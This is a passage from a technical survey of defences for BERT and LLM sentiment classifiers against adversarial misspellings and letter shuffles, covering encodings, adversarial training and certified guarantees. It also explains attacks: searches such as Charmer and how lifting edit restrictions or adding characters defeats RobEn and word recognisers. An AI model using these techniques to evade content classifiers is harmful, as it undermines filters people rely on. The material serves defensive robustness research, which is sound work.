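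Nobody seems to have trained such a model with the first-letter rule, but the fully sorted model offers indirect evidence. Sorting all the letters also undoes first-letter shuffles, so the model's score of about 0.84 is also its worst-case accuracy against them, assuming that the test reviews were sorted too. The first-letter encoding keeps more information and should do at least as well with enough training. However, Sperduti and Moreo left words of three letters or fewer unchanged to make the two sorted models comparable, so changing "not" to "nto" would still alter the model's input. A developer who wants the full guarantee has to sort those words too.

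### Keeping an ordinary BERT

Training a language model from scratch takes a lot of computation, and a small one starts with lower accuracy. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) avoids both problems by using the most common word in each group that the encoding merges to represent the whole group. The classifier then receives ordinary English words, so the developer can start from a standard pretrained BERT.

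For first-letter shuffles, such a system needs only a lookup table:

1. Take a large list of words with their frequencies, and compute the sorted form of each.
2. For each sorted form, store the commonest word that has it. "Baefiltuu" leads to "beautiful", and the form shared by "best" and "bets" leads to whichever is commoner, presumably "best".
3. Replace every word in a review by the word stored under its sorted form. If there is none, use BERT's mask token, which normally marks a missing word.
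4. Train BERT on reviews converted in this way, and convert new reviews before classifying them.

The two-line proof still applies, because the table uses only the sorted form. The system resembles a spelling corrector, but it ignores context and gives the same output for every shuffle of a word. It changes a correctly spelled "bets" to "best" in every review, including the training reviews, so the classifier can learn to allow for it.

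Jones and colleagues tested this on inner shuffles, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. They let the attacker shuffle every word in a text, but their search tried only five random shuffles per word. On SST-2, this search reduced an ordinary BERT's accuracy from 93.8% to 28.1%. BERT with the encoding scored 93.2%, both on clean text and in the worst case.

The loss of 0.6 points could be due to chance, and this is probably the best published result for any defence against shuffling on a sentiment task. The undefended BERT's 28.1% is also an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy when an attacker may apply first-letter shuffles to every word.

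The encoding reduced accuracy more on other tasks. Over six GLUE tasks, average accuracy on clean text fell from 86.2% to 81.4%. The largest drops, of eight to ten points, were on two inference tasks, perhaps because the system masked names and numbers that weren't in its vocabulary.

Jones and colleagues didn't test the first-letter version. It would merge more words, so it might lose somewhat more than 0.6 points on SST-2. The semi-character variant that ignores the position of the last letter restored almost as many words as the original, which suggests the extra loss would be small. A developer can measure this loss by training BERT once with each table and comparing the two scores on clean reviews.

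### Grouping words that share a typo

Sorting works because shuffles divide words into separate groups. If "beuatiful" is a shuffle of "beautiful" and "blufituae" is a shuffle of "beuatiful", then "blufituae" is also a shuffle of "beautiful". Other typos don't divide words this way. Adding a letter to "at" can give "aet", and so can dropping one from "abet". Since "aet" could mean either word, a system must either treat "at" and "abet" alike or let the typo change its input for one of them. "Abet" also shares typos with other words, and the chain soon links words that have little in common.

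Robust Encodings, or RobEn, is a general method for choosing which words to group. Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one edit in every word by adding, dropping or replacing a letter, or by swapping two adjacent letters. The first and last letters must stay the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under these rules.

The method weighs two aims against each other. *Stability* means that the typos of a word should lead to as few different encodings as possible. Let B(w) be the set of allowed versions of word w, including w itself, and π(w′) the encoding of version w′. The encodings an attacker can produce from w are

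B_π(w) = {π(w′) : w′ in B(w)},

and the stability of a grouping G is

Stab(G) = −Σᵢ ρ(wᵢ) |B_π(wᵢ)|,

where ρ(wᵢ) is the frequency of word wᵢ as a share of all words, and |B_π(wᵢ)| is the number of encodings it can produce. The best possible value is −1, when every word has just one. If a misspelling could come from several words, it gets the encoding of the commonest, which keeps the count low for the words that occur most.

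Putting all words into one group would give perfect stability and a useless classifier. *Fidelity* measures how much the grouping preserves:

Fid(G) = −Σᵢ ρ(wᵢ) ‖vᵢ − μᵢ‖².

Here vᵢ is a vector with a 1 in the position for word wᵢ and 0 everywhere else, and μᵢ is the average of these vectors over the word's group, weighted by frequency. Fidelity is 0, its highest value, when every word has its own group. Merging two words with frequencies p and q lowers it by 2pq/(p + q). If each word makes up 1% of the text, fidelity falls by 0.01. If one makes up 1% and the other 0.01%, it falls by only about 0.0002. Merging a common word with a rare one therefore lowers fidelity much less than merging two common words.

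The method looks for the grouping with the highest value of

Φ(G) = γ Fid(G) + (1 − γ) Stab(G),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. It starts with every word in its own group, repeatedly makes the merger that raises Φ the most, and stops when no merger would raise it. Jones and colleagues chose γ = 0.3 because it gave the highest worst-case accuracy on SST-2's development data. They also tried a version that considers only stability, which groups all words connected by any chain of shared typos.

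With either version, a program can calculate the exact worst-case accuracy. It lists the possible encodings of each word in a review, forms every combination and runs the classifier on each. If two words have two possible encodings each, another has three and the rest have one, there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 inputs to try. An SST-2 review has about 10⁹⁷ misspelled versions on average, but with γ = 0.3, 66% of reviews have only one possible encoding. Jones and colleagues counted a text as a failure if it had more than 10,000 encodings, which happened in 0.009% of cases.

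They compared RobEn with an ordinary BERT, a BERT trained on extra copies of the data with random typos added (*augmentation*), and Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser using the neutral word "a".

| System | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | Six tasks, clean | Six tasks, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8% | 8.7% | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with augmentation | 92.2% | 17.1% | 83.1% | 12.2% |
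| Word recogniser and BERT | 89.6% | 53.2% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| RobEn, stability only | 80.6% | 80.1% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| RobEn, γ = 0.3 | 83.1% | 80.7% | 76.1% | 71.3% |

RobEn's scores under attack are exact, but those for the other three systems come from a limited search, so their true worst-case accuracy may be lower. RobEn's average of 71.3% is therefore at least 36 points higher than the recogniser's 35.3%. When Jones and colleagues ran the same kind of search on RobEn, they got 73.4%, so the search overestimated worst-case accuracy by about two points even on a system with few possible inputs.

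The recogniser does much worse here than in its original tests because the attacker may misspell every word instead of one or two. But misspelling four words was enough to bring RobEn's accuracy down to its worst-case level on each of the six tasks.

RobEn, which protects against all these typos, lowers clean accuracy on SST-2 by 10.7 points, while the encoding that covers only inner shuffles lowers it by 0.6. The inner-shuffle encoding gives higher overall accuracy than an undefended BERT once inner-shuffle attacks affect about 1% of reviews. Against typo attacks, RobEn overtakes the undefended BERT when about 13% of reviews are attacked, and the recogniser at about 19%. A better search for attacks would lower these thresholds if it did more damage to the other systems.

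RobEn's guarantee covers only the edits used to build its groups, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues later defeated RobEn by letting the attacker use characters other than lower-case letters. The sorted form is the better choice for a developer who expects only shuffles, because RobEn's larger groups add little protection against them and lower accuracy by about ten points.

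## Training the classifier on misspelled text

Word recognisers and sorted encodings change the text before the classifier receives it. A developer can instead leave the text unchanged and train the classifier to handle misspellings. The system then needs no extra model and no corrector that might wrongly change a name. But unlike letter sorting, this method has no proof of robustness, so developers can judge it only by test results, which seem to conflict.

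### Three ways to vary the training text

*Data augmentation* adds random misspellings:

1. Copy each training review.
2. Misspell one or more randomly chosen words in the copy.
3. Give the copy the same label as the original.
4. Train the classifier on the originals and copies together.

*Adversarial training* adds only misspellings that fool the classifier at its current stage:

1. Train the classifier on clean reviews.
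2. Search for misspellings that make it mislabel some of them.
3. Add the misspelled reviews, with their correct labels, and train further.
4. Search again on the updated classifier, and stop when accuracy under attack no longer rises on a separate set of reviews.

The repeated search makes this much slower than augmentation, but without it the classifier would train only on misspelled texts that it may already classify correctly.

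*Stochastic tokenisation* keeps the spelling correct and varies how the tokeniser cuts it. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, describe a version called StochasTok:

1. Tokenise the text as usual, so that "revolution" might be a single token.
2. Pick a token at random and replace it with two shorter tokens from the vocabulary that spell the same string.
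3. Repeat until the text has the desired number of extra cuts.

An older method, BPE-dropout, does something similar by randomly skipping some of the tokeniser's merges. Either method trains the model on many token sequences for the same word, and the developer can go back to the normal tokeniser after training.

### Chosen swaps and random shuffles

Pruthi and colleagues tested the first two methods on BERT. For augmentation, they added one copy of each training review with a single random edit. For adversarial training, they added a random selection of the misspelled reviews that fooled the current model, and repeated this until it stopped helping. They then attacked each model with the most harmful edits their search could find.

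| Training | Clean | One swap | Two swaps | One added letter | One edit of any kind | Two edits of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3% | 64.1% | 47.4% | 46.2% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Augmentation | 90.2% | 68.3% | 50.6% | 43.6% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial | 89.6% | 69.2% | 52.9% | 50.0% | 47.0% | 20.2% |

One swap lowers the ordinary model's accuracy by 26.2 points, and adversarial training recovers only 5.1 of them. Against two edits of any kind, BERT did worse with either method than with no defence. The figures in the last three columns are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 reviews, with a margin of error of about ±4 points. The difference between 45.8% and 47.0% could therefore easily be chance, but the fall from 24.6% to 15.8% probably isn't.

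*Mischief* seems to contradict this. When de Wynter shuffled the inner letters of words in both the training and test texts, the four transformers scored about as well on average as they had when trained and tested on clean text. The training did hurt performance on some tasks. On clean test sets, it tended to lower SST-2 scores, although XLNet's score rose when at least 75% of eligible words in the training texts were shuffled.

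De Wynter's test texts contained random shuffles, whereas Pruthi and colleagues looked for the worst edit. Suppose that training halves the chance that a random swap changes the label, from 4% to 2%. In a test with one random swap per review, half as many labels would change. But the nine-word review about a triumph has 27 possible swaps. If their effects were independent, a search through all of them would still find one that changes the label 42% of the time, compared with 67% before training. A search through the 2,519 inner shuffles of "beautiful" would almost certainly succeed at either rate.

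The amount of damaged text in training also differed. Each of Pruthi and colleagues' copies contained one misspelled word, so a copy of that review would contain at most one of its 27 swaps. At its highest rate, *Mischief* ran every word of more than three letters in every training text through the shuffler.

Even so, the shuffler can cover only a small part of what is possible for a long word. De Wynter gives a formula for the chance that two random inner shuffles of an *n*-letter word come out the same, but it is wrongly squared. The first shuffle can be anything, and only the second has to match it, so if the inner letters are all different, the chance is

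1/(n − 2)!

For a five-letter word this is 1 in 6, not 1 in 36. The number of possible orders also determines how many of them a model will meet in training. If a word occurs 50 times and the program shuffles it at random each time, the model should see about this share of its possible orders:

| Word | Orders, inner shuffle | Share seen | Orders, first-letter shuffle | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
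| great | 6 | over 99% | 24 | 88% |
| boring | 24 | 88% | 120 | 34% |
| beautiful | 2,520 | 2% | 20,160 | 0.2% |

(The counts include the correct spelling.)

De Wynter suggests that these models resist the shuffles partly because they are large enough to memorise new examples. That could work for a short word like "great", but for a long one like "beautiful" the models must have learned something more general, such as recognising a word from a few surviving fragments or relying on whichever words are still readable. Relying on the readable words would be enough to pass a test that shuffles randomly chosen words, but a review whose sentiment depends on one adjective would be as vulnerable as before.

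Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to search for the worst shuffle on a model trained with *Mischief*. It would take little computation, since Jones and colleagues needed only five random shuffles per word to fool an ordinary BERT on most reviews.

Pruthi and colleagues also say their results were poor because the models, despite a low training error, could not handle misspellings of words that were new at test time. A typical test review contains about one such word, and an attacker can choose to misspell it. They also point out that a sentiment label is an indirect way to teach spelling. The classifier gets one label for a whole review, however many words are misspelled, while a word recogniser is given the right answer for each word.

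Augmentation also seems to give little protection against other searches, including the one Jones and colleagues used to compare it with RobEn. In *MockingBERT*, Jezabek and Singh (2022) found that augmentation lowered accuracy under attack on IMDB reviews from 60.6% to 53.6%, while accuracy on clean reviews barely changed.

### Searching at every training step

Adversarial training can do much better than it did for Pruthi and colleagues. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 using their Charmer search to find a harmful one-character edit of the training sentences as training went on. They used an objective called TRADES, which in outline minimises

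L(f(x), y) + β D(f(x), f(x′)).

Here f(x) is the model's output for the clean sentence x, y is the correct label and x′ is the misspelled version that the search found. L measures the error on the clean sentence, D measures how far the two outputs differ, and β sets the weight of D. The model therefore has to classify the clean sentence correctly and give nearly the same output for its worst misspelling.

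For comparison, they trained other copies of BERT in the same way but with TextGrad, an attack that replaces whole tokens. Each result except the ordinary model's is an average over five training runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success, one character edit | Accuracy under that attack | Attack success, word replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 33.3% | 95.16% |
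| With Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 69.5% | 95.17% |
| With TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 26.4% | 71.36% |

The fourth column is calculated from the two before it. Training with Charmer more than doubled accuracy under a one-edit attack but gave no protection against word replacement. Training against word replacement gave no protection against misspellings. It also lowered clean accuracy by more than eleven points, so the model did worse under a one-edit attack than the ordinarily trained one.

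A gain of 36 points is hard to reconcile with the 1.2 points that Pruthi and colleagues got against one edit of any kind. One possible reason is that the search for misspellings ran continually, so they always targeted something close to the current model. Another is that TRADES penalises any change in the output, even if the label stays right. The amount of data may also matter, because the usual GLUE version of SST-2 has about ten times as many examples as the set of whole sentences that Pruthi and colleagues used. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

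Charmer training lowers accuracy on clean text by 5.2 points, so it raises overall accuracy only if an attacker alters more than about 13% of reviews. Part of that loss may come from the experimental set-up rather than the defence, because the ordinary model appears to be a ready-made BERT, while the others were trained for a single pass through the data. Charmer's search is also slow because it runs the model hundreds of times per sentence.

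The test used the same one-edit attack as the training. This is a fair way to check whether the method works at all, but "blufituae" is at least five edits from "beautiful", far beyond the one-edit changes used in training. To defend against first-letter shuffles, a developer could keep the TRADES objective and replace Charmer with a search over shuffles. For each training review, the program might try twenty shuffles of each of the two most influential words and keep the one that changes the output most. The search would be weak, but the program would run it again at every training step.

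### Training the part that reads the letters

A classifier built on subwords has to learn the meaning of thousands of odd token sequences that misspellings produce. Two groups instead gave the classifier a new input layer that reads letters, and trained that layer to produce the same vectors for a misspelled word as for its correct spelling.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Character-Level Word Embedding and Adversarial Stability Training to Defend Adversarial Text*, trained the letter-reading network and the classifier together. In every pass through the data, their program misspelled each word of each sentence by swapping two neighbouring letters or by replacing, deleting or adding one. The training then minimised the sum of three losses:

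L = L_true + α L_noisy + β L_diff.

L_true is the classification error on the clean sentence, L_noisy is the error on the misspelled one, and L_diff is the average squared difference between the vectors of each word and its misspelling. The weights α and β were both 1. The training misspellings are random, so despite its name, the method is augmentation with an extra penalty rather than adversarial training in the sense used here.

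Over five datasets, including SST, accuracy fell by an average of 6.81% under attack and 5.17% when the program replaced words with misspellings that people had really made. The attack was weaker than a full search because it used the model's gradients to find the important words but then misspelled them at random, with the same four edits as in training. It could make up to 30 letter edits, enough to misspell every word of an average SST sentence, so on that dataset the choice of words hardly mattered. These results are closer to those of a heavy random test than to a worst case. For shuffling, the test has the advantage that swaps could involve the first or last letter, which most experiments rule out.

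MockingBERT replaces a finished classifier's tokeniser and embedding table and leaves the rest unchanged. Jezabek and Singh built a network that reads text letter by letter and predicts at each letter whether a token ends there and, if so, what its embedding should be. They ran BERT's own tokeniser on 64,000 sentences from books, then misspelled many of the sentences and trained the network to produce the tokens and embeddings of the clean versions. The network therefore learns about spelling before it is connected to any sentiment classifier, and it can serve several classifiers. Training all the versions in the paper took slightly more than 20 hours on modest hardware.

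The test misspelled up to ten of the words most typical of each review's label, with one edit per word and up to four tries for each. The table also includes RobEn, the encoding that groups words sharing typos.

| System | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked | Yelp, clean | Yelp, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.4% | 42.2% | 88.0% | 60.6% | 95.2% | 71.2% |
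| MockingBERT with BERT | 86.2% | 57.0% | 86.8% | 70.6% | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| RobEn with BERT | 75.8% | 72.6% | 78.6% | 72.0% | 90.4% | 86.4% |

On long Yelp reviews, MockingBERT restored most of the accuracy lost to the attack without reducing accuracy on clean text. On short SST-2 sentences, it lowered clean accuracy by five points, and accuracy under attack was still only seven points above guessing. Ten misspelled words are half of an average SST-2 sentence but a small part of a Yelp review, so only the Yelp review has enough remaining text to make up for imperfect embeddings.

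The attack was also fairly light, allowing only ten misspelled words. When Jezabek and Singh allowed forty, the ordinary BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews fell to 26.6%, but they didn't run this heavier attack on MockingBERT. They also found that the letter-reading network helps only if it is trained on misspellings. A version trained on clean sentences had 56.4% accuracy under attack on IMDB, slightly worse than BERT alone.

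### Fine-tuning language models on noisy text

Tao and colleagues tried augmentation on large language models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for sentiment classification, once on clean text and once with random letter replacements in some of the training inputs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters (here about 0.5% of the total) and leaves the rest alone. Accuracy on SST-2 was as follows:

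| Characters replaced in the test | None | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 91% | 88% | 83% | 77% | 71% | 55% |
| Trained with noise | 91% | 89% | 88% | 79% | 77% | 74% |

The gains of 5, 6 and 19 points at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30% came without any loss on clean reviews. The largest gain is at 30%, where about five in six five-letter words contain a wrong letter, more damage than most attackers would risk. The gain at 15% is only two points, so some of the variation between rates is probably chance.

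Noisy training worked less well in the other tests. It lowered the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by three points on clean SST-2 reviews, and also lowered it at every noise rate except 30%. On news classification, it reduced the larger model's clean accuracy from 76% to 72% and again helped only at the highest noise rate. All the noise was random and replaced letters rather than moving them, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method defends against an attack that searches for the most damaging shuffle.

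In a separate experiment, Tao and colleagues measured how far letter noise shifted several models' next-token predictions. Training on text with damaged letters reduced the average shift from 0.30 to 0.17, but so did training on text with missing words. The two averages cover different sets of models, but some of the benefit may still come from learning to manage without a word rather than learning to read its misspellings. A developer can check this by training a second classifier on reviews with deleted words and comparing it, on shuffled text, with the one trained on misspellings.

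### Unusual cuts of correctly spelled words

Stochastic tokenisation works well against the problem it was designed for. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words contains the most *b*'s. After ordinary training, the model answered 94.0% of questions correctly with normal tokens. Its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when they split the same text into tokens at random, and to 6.1% when they searched for the most harmful splits.

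Training with random cuts removed nearly all of the first loss. A version called Uniform-K protected best against chosen cuts, keeping accuracy at 69.6%. It picks evenly among all the ways to cut a text with a given number of splits. StochasTok protects less well because it can't produce some cuts. It only ever splits a token in two, so it can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary.

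An attacker who types a review into a website can choose the spelling but can't directly control how the tokeniser splits the words, so these results matter for shuffling only if they carry over to misspelled text. They might for light edits. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", and a model that was often trained on "doctor" split into "doct" and "or" should have learned more about what "doct" means. "Beuatiful" also keeps the string "tiful". But the heavily shuffled "blufituae" shares no pair of adjacent letters with "beautiful", so the two words can share only single-letter tokens.

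The only direct evidence comes from a tiny 50-million-parameter model that Steger and colleagues trained from scratch and tested on *TokSuite*. Stochastic tokenisation raised its accuracy on keyboard errors from 29% to 41%, apparently five more right answers out of 41, but lowered its accuracy on similar-looking words from 54% to 46% and its overall accuracy from 37.5% to 36.2%. These results are too weak to establish stochastic tokenisation as a defence against misspelling, though combining it with shuffled training text would be easy to try.

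### Choosing the training mix

Light typos in the training data do little harm. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 to classify Yelp reviews, with typos in about a tenth of the words in 20% to 40% of the examples. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the result with clean data. Wrong labels did far more damage. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered Qwen2's accuracy from 94.4% to 57.7%. This is a reason to be careful with heavy shuffling. If it makes the only adjective that shows a review's sentiment unreadable, the label no longer follows from the text, and the example may teach the model something false.

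A training set of half clean and half misspelled text is a reasonable starting point. The program should draw new misspellings in every pass through the data, as Liu and colleagues did, so that ten passes show the model up to ten versions of each word without lengthening training.

**Which edits to include.** Training a model on one kind of edit can weaken it against another. MockingBERT scored 74.4% on attacked IMDB reviews when its training edits changed only letters, and 70.6% when they also added and removed spaces. Against an attack that could also change spaces, the letter-only version scored 60.2% and the other version scored 69.0%. Developers should therefore train on the edits that attackers are likely to use and accept a small loss of accuracy for each extra kind.

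A uniform random shuffle rarely produces light misspellings. Only six of the 20,159 first-letter shuffles of "beautiful" are adjacent swaps that leave both ends in place, so training could run for weeks without including "beuatiful", the misspelling a careless typist is most likely to make. The program should draw adjacent swaps, inner shuffles and first-letter shuffles separately, in fixed proportions.

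For most developers, the best time to add misspelled text is while the model is learning the classification task. Tao and colleagues tried to make finished language models more robust by training their last four layers on noisy text. At one learning rate, accuracy on the models' tasks collapsed to nearly zero. At a tenth of that rate, the models kept their clean accuracy but gained only five to eight points on SST-2. Adding misspelled text during pre-training is expensive and can make the model worse at predicting normal text, as it did for the tiny model that Steger and colleagues trained.

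A classifier can also become good at its training misspellings without becoming robust. Several signs show up during training if the developer keeps some words and some kinds of edit out of it:

- Accuracy is high on misspellings of words from the training reviews but low on misspellings of other words. This is the failure that Pruthi and colleagues describe.
- Accuracy rises for one kind of edit and falls below the undefended model's for another, as it did for added letters after their augmentation.
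- Accuracy on random shuffles keeps improving, while accuracy under even a short search stays flat.
- Accuracy on clean reviews starts to fall partway through. With TextGrad, clean accuracy and accuracy under character edits both rose for about 400 steps and then declined.

More passes over the same misspellings will usually make the first problem worse. Shuffling the letters of words in unlabelled film reviews may help more, since L_diff needs only a word and its misspelling. Unlabelled reviews can also supply words that the labelled ones lack.

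## Testing a defended classifier beyond the shuffles it was built for

Every defence relies on some assumption about what attackers will type. A sorted encoding is designed for attackers who only move letters and leave the first one alone. A spell checker is designed for misspellings within a few edits of the right word. Testing a defence only against the attacks it was designed for can show that it works as intended, but not that it will stop an attacker. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) observe in *CERT-ED* that later attacks routinely break published defences.

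An attacker who knows how a defence works will look for the easiest edit it doesn't cover, so the tester needs the same knowledge. Suppose a system sorts the letters of each word and masks any word it can't match. A tester who doesn't know this could try thousands of shuffles without finding a weakness, but one who has read the code will try adding a letter. The system masks "beautifull", which shows that an attacker can remove any word from any review in the same way.

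The search also has to run on the whole system, including the defence. If the tester finds misspellings that fool the bare classifier and then passes them through the defence, the result is a transfer rate, which is usually much lower than the success rate of a direct attack.

### Removing five restrictions one at a time

Abad Rocamora and colleagues list five restrictions on the attacker in the tests that Pruthi and colleagues and Jones and colleagues ran on their defences. The attacker may not:

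- change the first letter of a word
- change the last letter of a word
- change words of fewer than four letters
- use anything other than lower-case English letters
- change the same word twice.

(The third doesn't quite fit Jones and colleagues, whose own example misspells "was" as "wis".)

To test how much the defences depended on these restrictions, Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran their Charmer search on SST-2 reviews, with up to ten edits per review. They tested BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser and BERT with Robust Encodings (RobEn), which groups words that share typos. They first applied all five restrictions, then removed one at a time, keeping the other four. The accuracies below are calculated from Charmer's success rates and the clean accuracies, which were 88.53% with the recogniser and 83.94% with RobEn.

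| Restriction removed | Recogniser: attack success | Recogniser: accuracy left | RobEn: attack success | RobEn: accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.34% | 26.3% | 0.96% | 83.1% |
| short words | 74.61% | 22.5% | 0.96% | 83.1% |
| same word twice | 74.09% | 22.9% | 5.46% | 79.4% |
| last letter | 93.91% | 5.4% | 71.72% | 23.7% |
| first letter | 98.58% | 1.3% | 88.93% | 9.3% |
| lower-case letters only | 99.22% | 0.7% | 98.09% | 1.6% |
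| all five | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last row shows that both defences can fail, and removing one restriction at a time helps explain why. The limits on short words and repeated changes matter little, but RobEn needs each of the other three because its groups cover only typos within them. A misspelling outside those three limits usually matches nothing, so RobEn masks the word.

Even with all the restrictions in place, the recogniser was weak because Charmer could misspell more words than the one or two that Pruthi and colleagues allowed. Without the restrictions, the recogniser no longer offered any protection, since Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to fool the classifier with it and 1.47 to fool BERT alone.

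These results are for general typos. Charmer needs two edits to swap two letters of a word, which the fifth restriction rules out, so the rows for the first and last letters contain no shuffled words. Those rows are still relevant to first-letter shuffles, because such shuffles also change the last letter of most words, and neither defence was designed for that.

The effect would probably differ in size between the recogniser and RobEn. Shuffling "beautiful" gives the recogniser just six new inputs, far fewer than general typos do, so it might lose less accuracy than the 93.91% success rate would imply. RobEn lacks this protection because the typos it covers don't include heavy shuffles such as "blufituae". An encoding that keeps the first letter and sorts the rest would be unaffected when the last letter moves, but it would fail on "ebautiful", where the first letter moves.

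A test that keeps the first and last letters of each word in place doesn't show that a defence can withstand shuffles that move the first letter. The tester has to let the last letter move, and should then let the first letter move too, because real attackers don't have to keep either letter in place.

### Whether the restrictions are fair

The restrictions are meant to keep each word readable. Jones and colleagues cite reading research, including Rawlinson's thesis, to justify keeping the first and last letters in place. Later measurements of reading speed support this choice, especially for the first letter.

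Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that an attack on a sentence classifier can change the meaning of one word as long as the sentence keeps its overall meaning. They also point out that real attacks add and remove spaces, which the restrictions forbid.

The evidence that meaning survives is a similarity score from a sentence-encoding model. For the classifier with the recogniser, the altered reviews averaged 0.90 without the restrictions and 0.85 with them. But the unrestricted attack also made fewer edits, which alone would raise the score, and no people judged the reviews.

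The argument about lost words works for reviews that express their opinion more than once, such as the one that also calls the film "a triumph", but not for "a beautiful film". Attacks also tend to target the words that matter most to the classifier, and people often need those words too. The argument is therefore weakest for short reviews such as those in SST-2.

However, readability doesn't justify all five restrictions equally. Most people would understand "beauti.ful" or "beau tiful" at once, so allowing only lower-case letters does little to keep text readable. Yet removing this restriction weakened both defences more than removing any other. Tests should therefore include spaces, digits and punctuation, even if they keep the end letters fixed for readability.

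A human test could settle the question for the end letters. The tester would take reviews that fooled the defended classifier only after one restriction was removed, and prepare three versions of each: the original, the attacked version and one with each altered word blanked out. Judges would give verdicts and type the misspelled words, as in the human check for shuffled reviews.

If judges can read the altered words, the restriction excluded legitimate attacks. If they can't read them but still give the original verdict on both the attacked and the blanked versions, Abad Rocamora and colleagues are right that the sentence doesn't need those words. If judges no longer give the original verdict, the restriction was justified for those reviews. Results should be reported separately for each restriction and for short and long reviews.

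The conclusion about RobEn would hold even if people kept the original verdict on only a quarter of the reviews that the attack flipped once it could move the last letter. The corrected success rate would still be about 18%, compared with 1% under the restrictions.

### What a guarantee adds to a search

Accuracy under the best available search is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A guarantee, or certificate, is a proof that no allowed edit changes the classifier's label for a particular review. *Certified accuracy* is the share of reviews that are labeled correctly and have such a proof, and it is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

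The gap can be very large. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained small convolutional networks that read SST sentences one character at a time. The attacker could replace up to three characters, each with one fixed neighbour on the keyboard. That allows up to 1,436,026 versions of a sentence, few enough to try them all.

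| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a search | Accuracy when every version is tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random misspellings added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Judged by the search, adversarial training looks like the best defence. But the search was the same one that had supplied its training examples, and the exhaustive check found failures on another 49% of the sentences. One was "you've seen them a million times", which changed from negative to positive when "seen" became "sern". (Jones and colleagues quote 74.9% as the robust accuracy of the interval method, but that is the adversarially trained model's score under the search.)

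The interval method follows the whole range of possible inputs through the network at once:

1. Work out the lowest and highest value that each number in the first layer could take under any allowed replacement.
2. Calculate the resulting range for each number in the next layer. For example, if a layer computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 1 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 1, the result must lie between 1 and 4.
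3. Repeat this up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for the other, no allowed replacement can change the label.

The calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones, so a failed proof doesn't mean an attack exists. To keep them narrow, Huang and colleagues trained the network to give the right label even at the worst end of its ranges. This lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. The ranges also tend to widen with each layer, and the method doesn't work on BERT, partly because a misspelling changes the number of tokens.

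The guarantee hardly covers shuffling at all. Swapping the *a* and *u* in "beautiful" replaces two letters, but the two keys aren't neighbours.

In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues published a method called LipsLev that also covers added and dropped characters. It limits how far one edit can change the difference between the scores for two labels. If that difference is *g* and one edit can change it by at most *G*, the number of edits the guarantee covers is

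k = ⌊g / G⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *g* = 2.7 and *G* = 1, for example, no two edits can change the label. The method needs only one run of the classifier, but its guarantees are weak. The version with the best certified accuracy on SST-2 had a clean accuracy of 69.69%. LipsLev certified 18.69% of reviews against one edit, although trying every edit showed that the true figure was 45.22%. Against two edits, it certified only 1.83%. Even an adjacent swap counts as two edits. LipsLev also works only for small convolutional networks so far.

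### Guarantees that count whole words

CERT-ED's guarantee covers shuffling much better because it counts changed words instead of changed letters. A word here is anything between spaces, so changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful", "blufituae" or "ebautiful" counts as one edit.

The system makes thousands of copies of a review, deletes each word of each copy at random with probability *p*, and classifies what is left. The label with the most votes wins. If an attacker has altered *r* words, the chance that a copy has lost all of them is *p*ʳ, and such a copy gives the same vote as it would have without the attack. At most a share 1 − *p*ʳ of the votes can therefore change. Since each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up, the label is safe if

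winner's share − runner-up's share > 2(1 − pʳ).

With *p* = 0.9 and two altered words, the right-hand side is 2(1 − 0.81) = 0.38. A review with 75% positive and 25% negative votes has a lead of 0.50, so its label is safe. With three altered words, the lead would have to exceed 0.54. Because the system estimates the shares from a sample of copies, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

On IMDB film reviews, which average 231 words, CERT-ED reduced clean accuracy from 93.47% to 88.26%, and the median guarantee covered two altered words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improved the method by deleting a larger share of the words in longer reviews. With a minimum deletion rate of 90%, clean accuracy on IMDB was 87.99% and the guarantee covered an average of 2.86 words. Raising the minimum to 95% lowered accuracy to 85.25% and extended the average guarantee to 4.26 words.

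| Method | Reviews | Edits covered | Clean accuracy | What the guarantee achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | SST | up to three replacements by a neighbouring key | 74.2% | 73.1% correct in the worst case |
| LipsLev | SST-2 | one character added, dropped or replaced | 69.7% | 18.7% certified |
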